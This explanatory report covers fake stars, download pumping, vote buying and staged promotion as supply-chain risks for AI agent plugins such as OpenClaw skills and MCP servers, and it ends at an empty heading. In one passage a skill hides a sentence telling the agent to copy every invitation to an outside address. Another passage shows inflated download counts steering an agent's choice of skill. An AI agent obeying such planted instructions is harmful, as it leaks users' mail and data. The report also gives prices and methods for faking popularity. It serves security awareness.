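# Manufactured popularity and supply chain risk in open source AI agent tooling

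## What are AI agent tools, and how do people find and install them?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by using other software to read files, run commands, search the web and send messages. Agents get many of these abilities from add-ons that strangers write and release as open source, which lets anyone use, change and share the code. There are tens of thousands of add-ons, too many for anyone to read, so developers look at how many people have starred or downloaded a project and how much people talked about it when it launched.

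People can buy or fake every one of those numbers. Manufactured popularity means stars, downloads, votes, forks or comments produced to make a project look more used or admired than it is. It becomes a security problem when it helps a supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they choose to install or already depend on.

### The parts and their names

A developer who wants an agent to answer routine email and book meetings will probably start looking on GitHub, the website where a large share of open source projects keep their code. Each project there has a repository, which stores the project's code, its other files and the history of every change to them, according to GitHub's *About repositories*. A fork is a personal copy of somebody else's repository. Its owner can change it without affecting the original, but according to GitHub's glossary the two stay connected,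 so the fork's owner can offer changes back. A watcher is a user who has asked for notifications about a project.

A GitHub star is a public bookmark that a user adds with one click, and the repository's page shows the total. GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars* says users can star a repository to find it again or to show appreciation to its maintainer, neither of which requires having run the code. On 17 April 2026, the main repository of OpenClaw, an open source AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer, had 359,370 stars and 73,120 forks. Anyone can see which accounts starred a public repository, and researchers who look for fake stars start from such records.

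A package is software bundled so that a single command can install it. A dependency is a package that other software needs in order to run. Installing a package usually also installs its dependencies, and their dependencies in turn, often without the developer noticing their names. People publish packages to and install them from public services called registries, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, and ClawHub for OpenClaw.

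Our developer could build the email assistant with an agent framework, a code library for writing programs in which a language model plans and uses tools. Extending an existing agent is less work, and the simplest way to do that is to add a skill. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a short description. When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill. If a request seems to match one of them, the agent reads the rest of the file, and it opens further documents or runs bundled scripts only when the task requires them. For a calendar skill, the agent loads only a line or two until someone asks for a meeting.

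An MCP server does a similar job through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The server runs either on the user's machine or on the internet, and it gives the agent actions to perform, data to read and ready-made prompts. One example in the MCP documentation is a travel assistant with one tool that creates calendar events and another that sends email, which is close to what our developer wants.

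The last option is an editor extension, an add-on for a program for writing code, such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. People install many coding assistants this way. "Agent plugin" is a convenient term for skills, MCP servers and the editor extensions that extend an AI agent.

### From search to installation

Suppose the developer searches GitHub for "calendar agent". Each result shows its star count. According to GitHub's *Sorting search results*, the developer can sort the results by relevance, stars, forks or latest update, so stars explicitly set the order only if the developer chooses that option. The developer has less control elsewhere on the site. GitHub's help pages state that many of its repository rankings depend on stars, and that its Explore section selects popular projects by star count.

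GitHub's trending page favors repositories that are quickly gaining attention. When GitHub (2013) introduced the page, it said that it recalculated the list eight times a day, for the past day, week and month, and showed only the top 25 repositories. The ranking combined stars, forks, commits (recorded changes to the code), follows and page views, and considered both their number and how recent they were. A small project with a burst of new stars can therefore appear above a famous one. GitHub may have changed the method since then. OSSInsight complains in *We Built a GitHub Trending Page That Actually Uses Data* that nobody knows how the ranking works. OSSInsight runs a competing page and so has a reason to say this, but GitHub did not explain how much each factor counted.

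Developers who build with a JavaScript framework will also search npm, which doesn't rank results by popularity by default. According to npm's *Searching for and choosing packages to download*, the default order depends on how well the search words match a package's title, description, readme file and keywords. The only adjustment moves spammy and brand-new packages down a little, and a new package may take up to two weeks to appear. Users can also sort by downloads or by the number of other packages that depend on each one. The menu once offered "popularity", "quality" and "maintenance" as well, but GitHub dropped all three as too vague, according to its *Announcing npm's New Simplified Search Experience* (2024).

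ClawHub has moved in the same direction, though more recently. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes the registry as it stood in March 2026, when skills with more downloads ranked higher in search results. In its example, a user looking for a Google Calendar skill notices the download counts first. Under the current rules in OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, ranking depends first on how well the query matches the skill's text, with extra credit for an exact name match and a small bonus for popularity. The bonus is logarithmic, so going from 100 to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. It is also capped, so engagement beyond a certain point adds nothing.

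Users browsing ClawHub can sort skills by downloads or stars. The "recommended" order draws on engagement and recency, and "trending" ranks skills by installs over the past seven days. Even without manipulation, install counts are incomplete. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the registry's command-line tool may report an install when the user is logged in, and users can turn the reporting off.

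The Visual Studio Marketplace, where the developer would look for an editor extension, displays ratings and reviews. It also gives some publishers a blue check mark. Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security* explains that, to get one, a publisher must prove ownership of a web domain and stay in good standing on the Marketplace for at least six months. The mark is much stronger evidence about who published an extension than about what its code does.

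Many people don't start their search at a registry. Third-party catalogues combine listings from several sources and rank them again. GitStar, a small catalogue, uses GitHub stars, package adoption on npm and PyPI, and data about MCP servers. GitStar's *Methodology & Editorial Standards* states that a ranking is not a security review. ClawHub lets outside directories reuse its listings if they link back and do not suggest that ClawHub endorses them. Because of this kind of reuse, an inflated count at the source can appear on several other sites and look like independent confirmation.

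Product Hunt is a launch site where makers present new products and visitors vote for them. The votes help decide which launches visitors see first, unlike the totals that a listing advertises to persuade them. ClawHub's own listing, for example, advertises more than 52,700 tools and 12 million downloads.

Finally, the developer may skip the search and ask the agent to find a suitable skill. Silverfort's researchers found that OpenClaw handled such a request by searching ClawHub and choosing among the results by name, summary and a relevance score. At that time, the download count fed into the score, so it influenced the choice even if the developer never saw it. Download counts still affect the score under ClawHub's current formula, but less than before.

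However a developer finds a skill, installing it takes one command, which copies the skill into the agent's workspace. The agent loads it when the next session starts.

### What an installed plugin can do

A phone app usually has to ask before it reads the contacts or uses the camera, but an agent plugin often doesn't have to ask for access. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill's instructions from the agent's own authority. A malicious skill can use the files, command line and stored passwords that the agent can reach, and it can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of OpenClaw skills, reports that people connect that agent to Slack workspaces, personal data, financial accounts and social media. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, judges that the damage could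 extend to nearly the whole system unless the user deliberately isolates the agent.

Other plugins have similar privileges. An extension in Visual Studio Code has the same permissions as the editor, so it can read and write files, contact other computers and start other programs. Since version 1.97, the editor has asked users to confirm that they trust a new publisher, but a user who confirms grants all these permissions at once. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server on the developer's own machine runs with the privileges of the program that launched it. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends running such servers in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with little access to the rest of the computer, and showing the user the exact command before anything runs.

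MCP servers on the internet have less access, since they cannot browse the developer's disk by themselves. Anthropic says that users log in separately to each server they connect to its Claude models, that the server's permissions mirror the user's access to the outside service, and that the user can disconnect it at any time. This protects users of an email assistant less than it seems to, because their access covers the whole mailbox. Each tool on such a server must also carry a declaration of whether it can change data, but the server's author writes that declaration.

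Unlike older software, agent plugins can do harm without containing harmful code. Our developer might install a calendar skill that has no scripts, only a page of scheduling advice. One sentence on that page could tell the agent to send a copy of every invitation and its attachments to an outside address, "for backup". The agent can do this without exploiting a software flaw because it already has permission to read and send mail. A scanner that looks only for malicious programs would miss the instruction. Anthropic, which created the skill format, warns that a malicious skill may direct the agent to leak data or take actions the user never intended. Other malicious skills do rely on code, and tell the agent or its user to run a "setup" command that fetches malware.

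The standard advice is to read a skill before installing it. Anthropic recommends using skills only from trusted sources and auditing any others file by file. OpenClaw tells users in its documentation to treat third-party skills as untrusted code, according to TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* This advice is sound, but an audit takes much longer than checking a download count, and few developers will do one for every small tool they try. Publishing a skill is easy, since anyone with an old enough GitHub account can upload to ClawHub. The minimum age was one week in an earlier version of OpenClaw's *ClawHub* guide.

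### Three ways to end up with the wrong tool

With manufactured popularity, false numbers persuade a developer to install a calendar skill that is listed under its real name and author. The skill might be new and have hardly any users, even though its page shows thousands of downloads. It therefore helps to ask whether real people produced the count.

In impersonation, a developer who has heard of a good calendar skill, for example, installs a different one with a very similar name or publisher profile. This can work even if the impostor's popularity numbers are low and haven't been faked. Some registries make impersonation easier than others. The Visual Studio Marketplace blocks authors from taking the names of official publishers and popular extensions. On ClawHub, two publishers can use the same short name for different skills, and only the owner's name in front of it distinguishes them.

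A hijacked package is harder to spot because the project is genuine. An attacker takes over the project's publishing account or build system and releases a harmful version under its name. The stars and downloads come from actual users, so a test for fake stars would not detect the attack. Victims don't have to choose a new tool to be affected, since existing users receive the harmful version when they update and others receive it as a dependency of something else.

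Reports on security incidents often conflate these attacks. Silverfort's report has "hijacking" in its title, but its researchers inflated the download count of a skill they had written themselves and didn't take over anyone else's package. The distinction matters because fake popularity and stolen passwords need different defences, such as removing fake stars for the first and improving account security for the second. Still, one attack can combine them. An impersonator has a reason to inflate the copy's numbers until it looks as established as the original, and an attacker who controls a respected developer's account can use it to recommend a new malicious tool.

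Most manufactured popularity outside malware campaigns is self-promotion. A founder wants to show investors growing popularity, or a job applicant wants a portfolio that looks busy, and the code works roughly as described. A developer misled by the inflated numbers gets a weaker tool than expected and takes on the ordinary risks of running a stranger's software, but doesn't get malware.

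## How are stars and download counts faked, and who pays for it?

A founder who wants a project to look more popular can find a website selling GitHub stars through an ordinary search. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways projects get fake stars. Sellers deliver them in batches, usually of 50 or 100. Developers trade stars through exchange sites and chat groups. Some projects give gifts to people who star them. GitHub forbids all three practices, and a star obtained through any of them is fake even if a real person clicked the button.

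### What a star costs

The price of a star depends largely on the account that gives it. The cheapest stars come from accounts that are used once or twice and then abandoned. More expensive ones come from accounts with a profile picture, some code of their own and years of history.

For *Tracking the Fake GitHub Star Black Market with Dagster, dbt and BigQuery*, a 2023 post for the data software company Dagster, Marlow bought stars from a cheap seller and an expensive one. The cheap seller charged $64 for a thousand stars and took a week to deliver an order of 500. The expensive one charged €0.85 a star and delivered 100 within 48 hours, to a test project that previously had three. A month later, all the expensive stars were still in place, while a quarter of the cheap ones had gone, probably because GitHub had removed the accounts. Buyers who pay more are therefore paying for stars that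 last longer, but every account that had starred the test project, whether cheap or expensive, disappeared within two days of Marlow's post.

Academic researchers have bought stars too. In May 2023, Shen, Sood and Weitzel ordered 50 stars for each of 25 new Python projects, for an experiment reported in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026). The stars all came from accounts about three weeks old. For *Understanding Promotion-as-a-Service on GitHub* (2020), Du, Yang and colleagues ordered 1,023 stars and forks for a test project, then searched GitHub for accounts that behaved like the ones that had delivered them. Most of the suspected accounts they found for 2018 were created between February 2013 and July 2016. Du and colleagues think the sellers bought, rented or stole many of these rather than opening them years in advance. About 78% of the suspected accounts had a personal picture,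 compared with 26% of a random sample of ordinary users.

Used accounts cost about $2.07 each on the dark web at the time, and a star sold for $0.40, so an account paid for itself with its sixth star. But an account can star a given project only once, so the seller needs a steady supply of customers and has to reuse the same accounts for all of them. StarScout, the detection program that He and colleagues built, looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same projects. At Marlow's low price of 6.4 cents per star, a $2.07 account would need 33 customers to break even, so a budget seller has good reason to use throwaway accounts instead.

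*Founders are trying to game GitHub* (Indie Hackers) reports that WIRED's editors paid $6 in cryptocurrency for 50 stars and lost them within a month. *Inside GitHub's Fake Star Economy* (Saxena, 2026) gives the most recent prices and sorts the market into tiers by account age.

| Source | Price per star | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | $0.40 | Quotes from sellers in chat groups, before 2020 |
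| Marlow | $0.064 and €0.85 | Purchases from two sellers, 2023 |
| Indie Hackers | $0.12 | One purchase by WIRED |
| He and colleagues | $0.10 to $1.62 | Prices advertised by seven sellers, July 2024 |
| Saxena | $0.03 to $0.90 | Price tiers, no purchase reported, 2026 |

The purchases are the best evidence, because the buyers knew what they had paid and could count what arrived, but these purchases were few and small. He et al. collected asking prices through a Google search, and they mention an upper limit of $2.00 that none of the sellers on their list charges. Saxena's figures warrant more caution, because the article puts the cheapest star at six cents in one place and three in another, and it repeats a seller's boast of having delivered 3.1 million stars. Still, the sources roughly agree that a star from a disposable account costs a few cents and one that is likely to last costs under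 a dollar. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #119*, expects GitHub's efforts against fake accounts to push prices up without ending the trade.

Estimates of the market's size are much less reliable. Du and colleagues estimate that sellers took in $3.41 million in 2018 and $4.37 million in 2019. They counted the stars and forks given by all suspected accounts, excluded those given to the thousand most popular projects, and multiplied the rest by the going price. They call the result a lower bound, but the method treats every remaining star as a sale, including free swaps and stars that an account gave to lesser-known projects as camouflage. The 2018 estimate is also hard to reconcile with other numbers in the same paper. The 28,258 suspected accounts that year gave an average of about 92 stars and 9 forks each, worth roughly $1.2 million at the stated prices. The trade was probably worth millions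 of dollars a year at most, and the published figures don't support a more precise estimate.

### Swaps and gifts

Developers with no budget can trade stars with each other. Du and colleagues studied a site whose members list their own projects and star everyone else's. The site automatically checks whether members have returned each star and publishes the names of those who haven't. The researchers also followed four chat groups for more than a year. They saw requests to promote about 20 projects a day, and some 20 to 30 members would report that they had obliged. Members of these groups don't need to think a project is good to promote it. The largest group had more than 1,020 members and charged $1.49 to join, so its owner would have earned about $1,520 in fees.

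Projects can also offer gifts to get stars from a larger audience. In 2021 the database project OceanBase, which began at the Chinese company Alibaba, offered presents to people who starred its repository. Developers complained, and OceanBase's chief technology officer apologized. In 2019 SK Telecom, South Korea's biggest mobile operator, reportedly gave free drinks to people who starred one of its projects. Cryptocurrency projects have offered tokens, which cost a company very little when it issues its own.

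The accounts behind gift stars can be genuine, with years of real work on them, so inspecting their profiles would reveal nothing wrong. Gift stars are also less clearly fake than bought ones, because someone who stars a database in exchange for a mug may well be a database engineer who will later try it. But the public count doesn't distinguish that engineer from the people who only wanted the mug.

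### Downloads without users

npm's download counts measure deliveries rather than use, although they seem more reliable than star counts. In 2014, npm called its statistics "naïve by design" and explained that it counts each time its servers successfully send out a package file. The recipients include build servers, which assemble and test software automatically, mirrors, which keep copies of the registry, and robots that download every package to analyze it. A new package can therefore show a few hundred downloads before anyone has tried it. The count also misses some installations, because a computer that has installed a package before will usually reuse its stored copy, which npm doesn't count.

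Anyone can add to that total on purpose. Richardson (2021), in *How I exploited NPM downloads... and why you shouldn't trust them*, reported getting more than a million downloads in a month, at no cost, for a package with almost no users. An automated program repeatedly downloaded the package's file without installing it, producing nearly a million downloads in one week. According to Saxena, this lifted the package above urql and mobx, two JavaScript libraries that people actually use.

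One of Richardson's readers objected that the experiment proved only that faking is possible, and that download counts would be worthless only if a significant share of packages faked them. Another replied that a single fake can do damage, because a developer looking for the popular package "express" might find "exxpress", see 30 million downloads and install it. Most package authors have no reason to inflate their numbers, so download counts may still be a rough guide to packages in general, but they are a poor guide to whether one unfamiliar package is safe, because an attacker has more reason than most to inflate them.

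The method still worked in 2026, according to *Download pumping* by the security company Tenable. Its researchers used an ordinary office laptop to add 17,000 downloads to a test package in about an hour. At that pace, they could add about 2.9 million in a week.

Tenable's main finding concerns a different method, which it calls download pumping. The attacker doesn't have to request any files, because mirrors and security scanners automatically fetch each new version of a package soon after it is published. A mirror fetches each version only once, so the traffic grows with the number of versions. An author who publishes hundreds of trivial updates gets hundreds of rounds of automatic downloads, plus a long release history that looks like the work of a busy maintainer.

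To measure the effect, Tenable published many versions of three test packages. In the first, only the version number changed, and each version received an average of 135.55 downloads. The second averaged 141.91 and contained a script that runs automatically during installation. Attackers often use such scripts to launch malware, so Tenable expected scanners to download this package more. In the third, the script itself changed with every version, and the average rose to 158.16. Tenable concludes that scanners download packages more often because they look suspicious. The averages fit that explanation, but Tenable tested only one package in each condition, and a gap of six downloads between two packages could easily be chance. The baseline result is more important, because it shows that even a package with no script and no new code can average more than 130 downloads per version that have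 nothing to do with users.

The researchers had first noticed the pattern in a real attack. The attacker created an npm package called ambar-src, filled it with harmless functions for handling numbers, text and time, and published 428 versions in two hours. Three days later, when the package had more than 30,000 downloads, the attacker released a malicious version. The package eventually reached 724 versions, including both harmless and malicious ones, and about 50,000 downloads.

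The 724 versions averaged about 69 downloads each (50,000 divided by 724), roughly half the rate in Tenable's tests. The early phase averaged about 70 (30,000 divided by 428). At the test rates, 724 versions would have collected between 98,000 and 115,000 downloads. Tenable doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps some robots skipped versions when the attacker was publishing more than three a minute, or perhaps fewer robots were active at the time. If real people made some of the 50,000 downloads, the automated rate was even lower. Because the rate varies, subtracting Tenable's rule of thumb of 100 to 150 downloads per version from a package's total doesn't give the number of real users.

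The attacker got some 30,000 downloads from two hours of publishing, and the office laptop would have produced about as many with direct requests in the same time. Pumping's advantage is therefore smaller than it sounds when Tenable argues that it beats direct requests because one upload yields over a hundred downloads. But pumping also creates a release history, which direct requests can't. A careful developer who distrusts the download count might check that history next, and would find hundreds of entries.

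PyPI, the Python registry, publishes more detailed records, including the software that made each download, so researchers can exclude known robots and mirrors. The remaining downloads may still include automated ones that nobody has identified. Shen and colleagues used a script to raise the median count of a random set of Python packages from about 20 to 100, and the added downloads fell into the category that the team treats as human. Tenable expects pumping to work on PyPI and other registries too, since they have similar mirrors and scanners, but it tested only npm.

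### Forks, contributors and commit histories

Forks are also for sale, and Du and colleagues found them priced at $0.50 each. A developer who distrusts stars and downloads may check forks instead, because copying a project suggests some intention to work on it. In He and colleagues' data, about 7% of the accounts in suspected campaigns divided nearly all of their activity between starring and forking, which suggests that some sellers offer both. A low fork count can still expose a careless buyer, but a healthy one proves little, since 100 forks for a project with 2,000 stars would cost $50.

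Commits can also be forged. GitHub lets people upload work they did earlier, for instance while offline, so a commit can carry an old date. Du and colleagues had sellers rewrite the history of their own test account. The account had made two contributions in 2016, but afterwards its page showed 190 for that year. Saxena counts at least seven free programs that produce such histories, and reports that complete GitHub profiles with five years of invented work sell for about $5,000.

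Contributors and their discussions seem harder to fake convincingly. Someone has to write a change and have it accepted, although a dishonest owner could accept trivial changes from bought accounts. He and colleagues found that the accounts in suspected campaigns rarely proposed changes, reported problems or wrote comments. This may reflect what customers ask for more than what sellers could provide, since there is little demand for fake discussions while most people look only at stars.

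### Job seekers, businesses and investors

Stars are cheap enough for individuals to afford. Du and colleagues found job advertisements on Zhaopin, a large Chinese recruitment site, that required applicants to own a project with a minimum number of stars, most often 100. An applicant could buy that many for $40 at the time. Small software companies bought stars as advertising. They put a limited trial version of their software on GitHub, linked it to their online shop and paid for stars in the hope of reaching the trending page.

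Startups have more at stake, because some investors treat stars as a sign of demand. The best-known figures come from *So How Many Stars Is Enough?* (Segall, 2023), which uses data on 80 developer-tool companies collected by Segall, a partner at the venture capital firm Redpoint. The median company with a released project had 2,850 stars at the seed round, usually a startup's first substantial funding, and 4,980 at the next round, Series A. Segall also writes that many venture firms scan GitHub for fast-growing projects with programs that use stars more than any other metric. Senthilkumar, also writing for Redpoint, lists about 2,000 stars, about 50 contributors and more than one fork for every 20 stars among the signs of a promising early project.

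A founder can use these benchmarks to decide how many stars to buy. Saxena calculates that 2,850 budget stars cost $85 to $285 and, based on seed rounds of $1 million to $10 million, puts the return at 3,500 to 117,000 times the outlay. But Saxena attributes the entire investment to the stars, and Segall's medians don't show that the stars brought in any of it.

Segall's data include only companies that raised money, so they can't show whether stars helped. That would require comparing the median of 2,850 stars with the median for similar companies that sought funding and failed. Of the 69 companies with a seed round, 15 had not yet released an open source project and so had no stars. Many of the counts date from the funding announcement, after investors had made their decision, so Segall describes them as upper bounds. A good product will also tend to attract both developers and investors,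 whether or not the investors look at the star count.

Other evidence for the link has the same weakness. Runa Capital, another venture firm, publishes a ranking of open source startups by growth in stars. In AIPressRoom's *The GitHub Black Market That Helps Coders Cheat the Popularity Contest*, a repost of WIRED's article, Runa partner Konstantin Vinogradov calls the ranking a good predictor of funding and says that around a third of the listed companies raised money within the following 12 months. Without the rate for comparable startups outside the ranking, we can't tell whether that is high. Saxena also cites an academic study in which startups active on GitHub were 15 percentage points more likely to have raised a round, but the study concerns activity on GitHub, which includes writing software, and not stars alone.

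The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that stars can attract attention. Segall compares a high star count to a strong résumé, which gets the applicant an interview but not the job. The programs that scan GitHub look for growth, which is cheap to fake when a project is small. Redpoint advises its companies that 10% a month is about the best growth they can expect. A project with 1,000 stars needs 100 more to match that, and at Marlow's lower price they cost $6.40. Inflated projects do seem to get onto investors' lists. Saxena reports that 47.4% of the stars were suspected fakes for a blockchain project at the top of Runa's ranking in the second quarter of 2025. Whether an investor then puts in money depends on much else, including the team, the market and, by Series A, evidence that companies are using the product. A founder might reasonably think a better chance of a first meeting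 is worth a few hundred dollars, but nobody has measured how much fake stars improve that chance.

### Malware

An attacker needs fewer stars than someone trying to impress an investor, because the attacker only has to persuade some people to run a program. He et al. describe a repository that was disguised as a blockchain application and stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. It had 111 stars, of which they suspect at least 109 were fake. At ten cents each, the fake stars would have cost about $11.

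On npm the numbers can be far larger, since downloads are free. Safety's *Russian hackers manipulate npm to make realistic packages* describes a malicious package that installed a program to steal data from the victim's web browsers. The package was first published on April 4, 2025, and was still new when npm showed 4.5 million downloads for the previous week. Even at the highest rate in Tenable's tests, the attacker would have needed more than 28,000 versions to reach that figure by pumping, so most of the downloads probably came about another way.

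## How are launches and online discussion staged?

Developers see a project's stars and downloads only after they find the project, so anyone who inflates those numbers still needs to attract visitors. A launch on a site such as Product Hunt can do this, because an early lead in votes puts a new product in front of many more people. Secretly organizing those votes is a form of astroturfing, which is paid or coordinated promotion presented as the spontaneous opinion of independent users. Other forms are undisclosed paid posts, AI-written comments and videos, and sock puppets, which are accounts that one person runs while posing as several people.

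### From early votes to a large audience

Product Hunt starts a new contest every day just after midnight Pacific time. In *How Much Does It Cost to Hit #1 on Product Hunt*, a developer who had recently launched a product there guesses that most visitors arrive six to nine hours later. By then the order is fairly settled, and the leaders keep the best places for the rest of the day. Cao (2019), in *Information Frictions in New Venture Finance*, found that a chance drop in rank reduced seed and early-stage fundraising by 9.5% relative to the average. This is better evidence than Redpoint's star benchmarks because the drop was unrelated to the product's quality.

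Hacker News is a discussion site owned by the startup investor Y Combinator. According to its FAQ, the site divides a story's points by a power of the story's age, so a story sinks unless it keeps getting votes. In the older code that *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) analyzes, each additional vote also counted slightly less than the one before.

Early votes matter even more under Reddit's published formula, which Herman explains in a blog post. A Reddit post needs ten times as many points to outrank one that is 12.5 hours younger, so the nine votes that take it from 1 point to 10 help it as much as the next 90. X has no daily contest, and a launch there spreads when accounts with many followers repost it.

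Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested whether early votes attract more votes. Over several months in 2013 and 2014, their program randomly gave 93,019 new Reddit posts an upvote, a downvote or nothing. Four days later, they recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes. A single upvote raised the average final score by 11% and made a post about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points. Upvotes on comments had no such benefit, but a downvote cut a comment's average score by 37%. Reddit may have changed its ranking since then, but random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of successful and unsuccessful launches.

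For AI tools, only such comparisons exist. Kraishan (2025), in *Launch-Day Diffusion*, followed 138 AI repositories posted to Hacker News in 2024 and 2025. They gained an average of 121 stars in the first day and 289 in the first week. The medians were much lower, because a few hits pulled up the averages. Kraishan doesn't claim that Hacker News caused the growth. Makers often announce a project in several places on the same day, so some of the stars may have come from elsewhere. If a promoter uses fake votes to get a project onto the front page, many of the stars that follow will come from real people, and a test for fake stars won't flag them.

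### How the sites police votes

Product Hunt's main defence is to weight each vote by the account that cast it. In *Vote selling on Product Hunt*, Kerzhner, who works for the site, explains that a vote from an account with a new Gmail address and no useful history counts for zero points. A vote carries significant weight if the account has a company email address, a legitimate LinkedIn profile and a record of good contributions. According to Crump's *How does Product Hunt ensure fair voting and prevent spam*, the site also uses automated detection, user reports and human review to remove votes it considers fake. In the earlier post *Let's talk about spam*, Product Hunt said it was testing a randomized homepage order, which would weaken the advantage of an early lead.

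One maker replied to Kerzhner that nobody can trust a leaderboard without knowing how much each vote counts, and asked the site to at least show whether each vote came from a verified account. Kerzhner refused to publish the weights because that would make cheating easier. This is a reasonable defence, but the secrecy means outsiders have to rely on the site's own account of how well the system works.

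Hacker News is equally secretive and has stricter rules. It forbids makers from asking anyone for upvotes, and penalizes or bans accounts and sites that do. Product Hunt lets makers tell their followers about a launch but warns against "overtly coordinated campaigns". Google's *Spam Policy* allows YouTube creators to ask for likes, but not to offer rewards for them. The same message to a mailing list could therefore be allowed on one site and break the rules of another.

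Around March 2026, Hacker News software that looks for voting rings (groups of people who agree to vote together) kept a story off the front page. The moderator who posts as dang reversed the penalty under a policy of interfering less with stories about Y Combinator or its startups. A user suggested that the software had mistaken innocent resubmissions of the same link for a ring. The moderator answered that only 10% of the votes had come from resubmissions. Nobody outside the site could check that figure or find out whether a ring had existed.

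Reddit's *Disrupting Communities* prohibits voting services and the use of multiple accounts to manipulate votes, and X's *Authenticity* (2025) requires accounts to be genuine about their "source, identity, and popularity". TechNave's *X suspended 800 million accounts in a year to combat spam* reports that X told British lawmakers it had suspended about 800 million accounts in 12 months for manipulation and spam. The figure covers every kind of spam on X, so it doesn't show how many software launches are staged there.

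### What bought votes deliver

In *How Much Does It Cost to Hit #1 on Product Hunt*, a developer reports receiving five offers to sell votes after launching a database product. The developer asked all five sellers for details. Three replied, quoting $1 to $2.50 a vote, which is more than most GitHub stars cost. All three said they organized voters through WhatsApp and Telegram groups. One shared a folder with a screenshot of every vote delivered. The screenshots came from visibly different phones and computers, so the developer concluded that real people had cast the votes.

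The folder covered 18 launches between December 31, 2025 and February 11, 2026. Two of the products had since disappeared from Product Hunt. Nine of the other 16 later showed fewer votes than the seller had delivered. Together these nine had received 329 paid votes but showed only 92 votes in total, so at least 237 paid votes were missing, presumably because Product Hunt removed them. None of the nine had ranked higher than ninth.

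The other seven launches finished between first and 11th, but most of their votes came from elsewhere. The first-place launch had bought 30 votes and later showed 572. The 30 may have arrived early and attracted some of the rest, or the product might have won anyway. The client may also have hired other sellers. The developer estimates that buying enough votes for first place, about 500, would cost $750. The largest order among these 18 was for 64 votes, so the records don't show whether buying 500 would work.

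One client, with at least $100 million in funding, was a vibe coding platform, which builds software from a user's plain-language description. This is the closest we have to a documented case of vote buying for a coding assistant. The evidence is weak because the developer chose not to name the company, and we don't know whether its managers, an employee or an outside agency placed the order.

Even records this incomplete are rare. The sites log who voted and when but don't publish the data. Outsiders mostly learn about campaigns that failed or whose sellers talked, so they can't tell whether successful ones are common or almost nonexistent.

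### Staged videos, reviews and news articles

Malware campaigns are better documented because security companies investigate them. Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* (June 17, 2026) describes an attacker who promoted fake trading bots and programs that supposedly predicted gambling results. The software watched the user's clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and replaced them with the attacker's own to divert the next payment. The attacker targeted cryptocurrency traders and gamblers rather than developers looking for AI agents, but the same methods could promote a malicious agent plugin.

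The attacker ran at least six GitHub accounts, and one repository had 146 stars and 62 forks. The YouTube videos looked like personal tutorials, with a mouse moving around a desktop and an AI-generated narrator in the corner. Their view counts rose in spikes, and enthusiastic comments appeared alongside complaints, apparently from real users, that the tools didn't work. Articles promoting the malware appeared on several legitimate news sites, all on April 27, 2026. Check Point couldn't tell whether the attacker had paid for them or used hacked sites. On VirusTotal, where a cautious user might check a suspicious file, accounts voted some of the programs harmless and called them safe.

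The clearest sign of faking was on SourceForge, another site that hosts software. It showed 44,485 downloads, of which 37,460 came from Android devices, although the attacker offered only Windows and macOS versions. Check Point suspects that an automated bank of phones generated the Android downloads. It also counts just over 5,000 downloads from GitHub as potential infections, but the attacker may have faked some of these too. Nobody knows how many victims the videos and reviews persuaded.

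### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, many running on OpenClaw. Posts in which agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness or start a religion made news around the world, and the site soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the site's database, which Moltbook had left open to anyone, listed only about 17,000 human owners. They averaged 88 agents each, but a typical owner may have had far fewer, since nothing stopped one person with a script from registering a million. The site also had no way to check that an AI had written a post.

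Far fewer agents were active on Moltbook than were registered. In February, the site's homepage showed more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that 175,036 agents posted or commented between January 27 and March 29, or about one for every 16 shown on the homepage. That count may miss some agents because the site limited how many comments the researchers could retrieve at once, and it excludes any agents that only read.

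It is harder to say how many of the active agents were acting on their own. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate this from the timing of their posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggested an autonomous agent, and one above 1.0 suggested human intervention. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

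These percentages are rough. A security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours during the study, and a gap that long can make an agent that posts on schedule look irregular. An agent that posted every four hours except during the outage, with 30 normal gaps and one of 44 hours, would score about 1.3, well inside the human range. Li takes the earlier return of irregular accounts after the shutdown as support for the method. But every agent needed its owner to log it in again, so the early return may show only that those owners were paying attention.

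Li's finding about comments depends less on such assumptions. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often less than a second apart, and their share of activity fell to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened. Li also reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed on the site. This is the best-documented case here of covert promotion involving AI agents, although the audience was more the general public than developers choosing a tool. Meta still bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

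None of this shows that OpenClaw's own popularity was fake. The project, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot (SiliconANGLE, 2026), went from obscurity to hundreds of thousands of stars within months, and nobody appears to have published evidence that it bought them. Fast growth is weak evidence that stars were bought, because worldwide news coverage can produce an equally steep rise. Some people may well have come to OpenClaw because of Moltbook's inflated numbers, but any stars they gave it were real.

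### Burying a security warning

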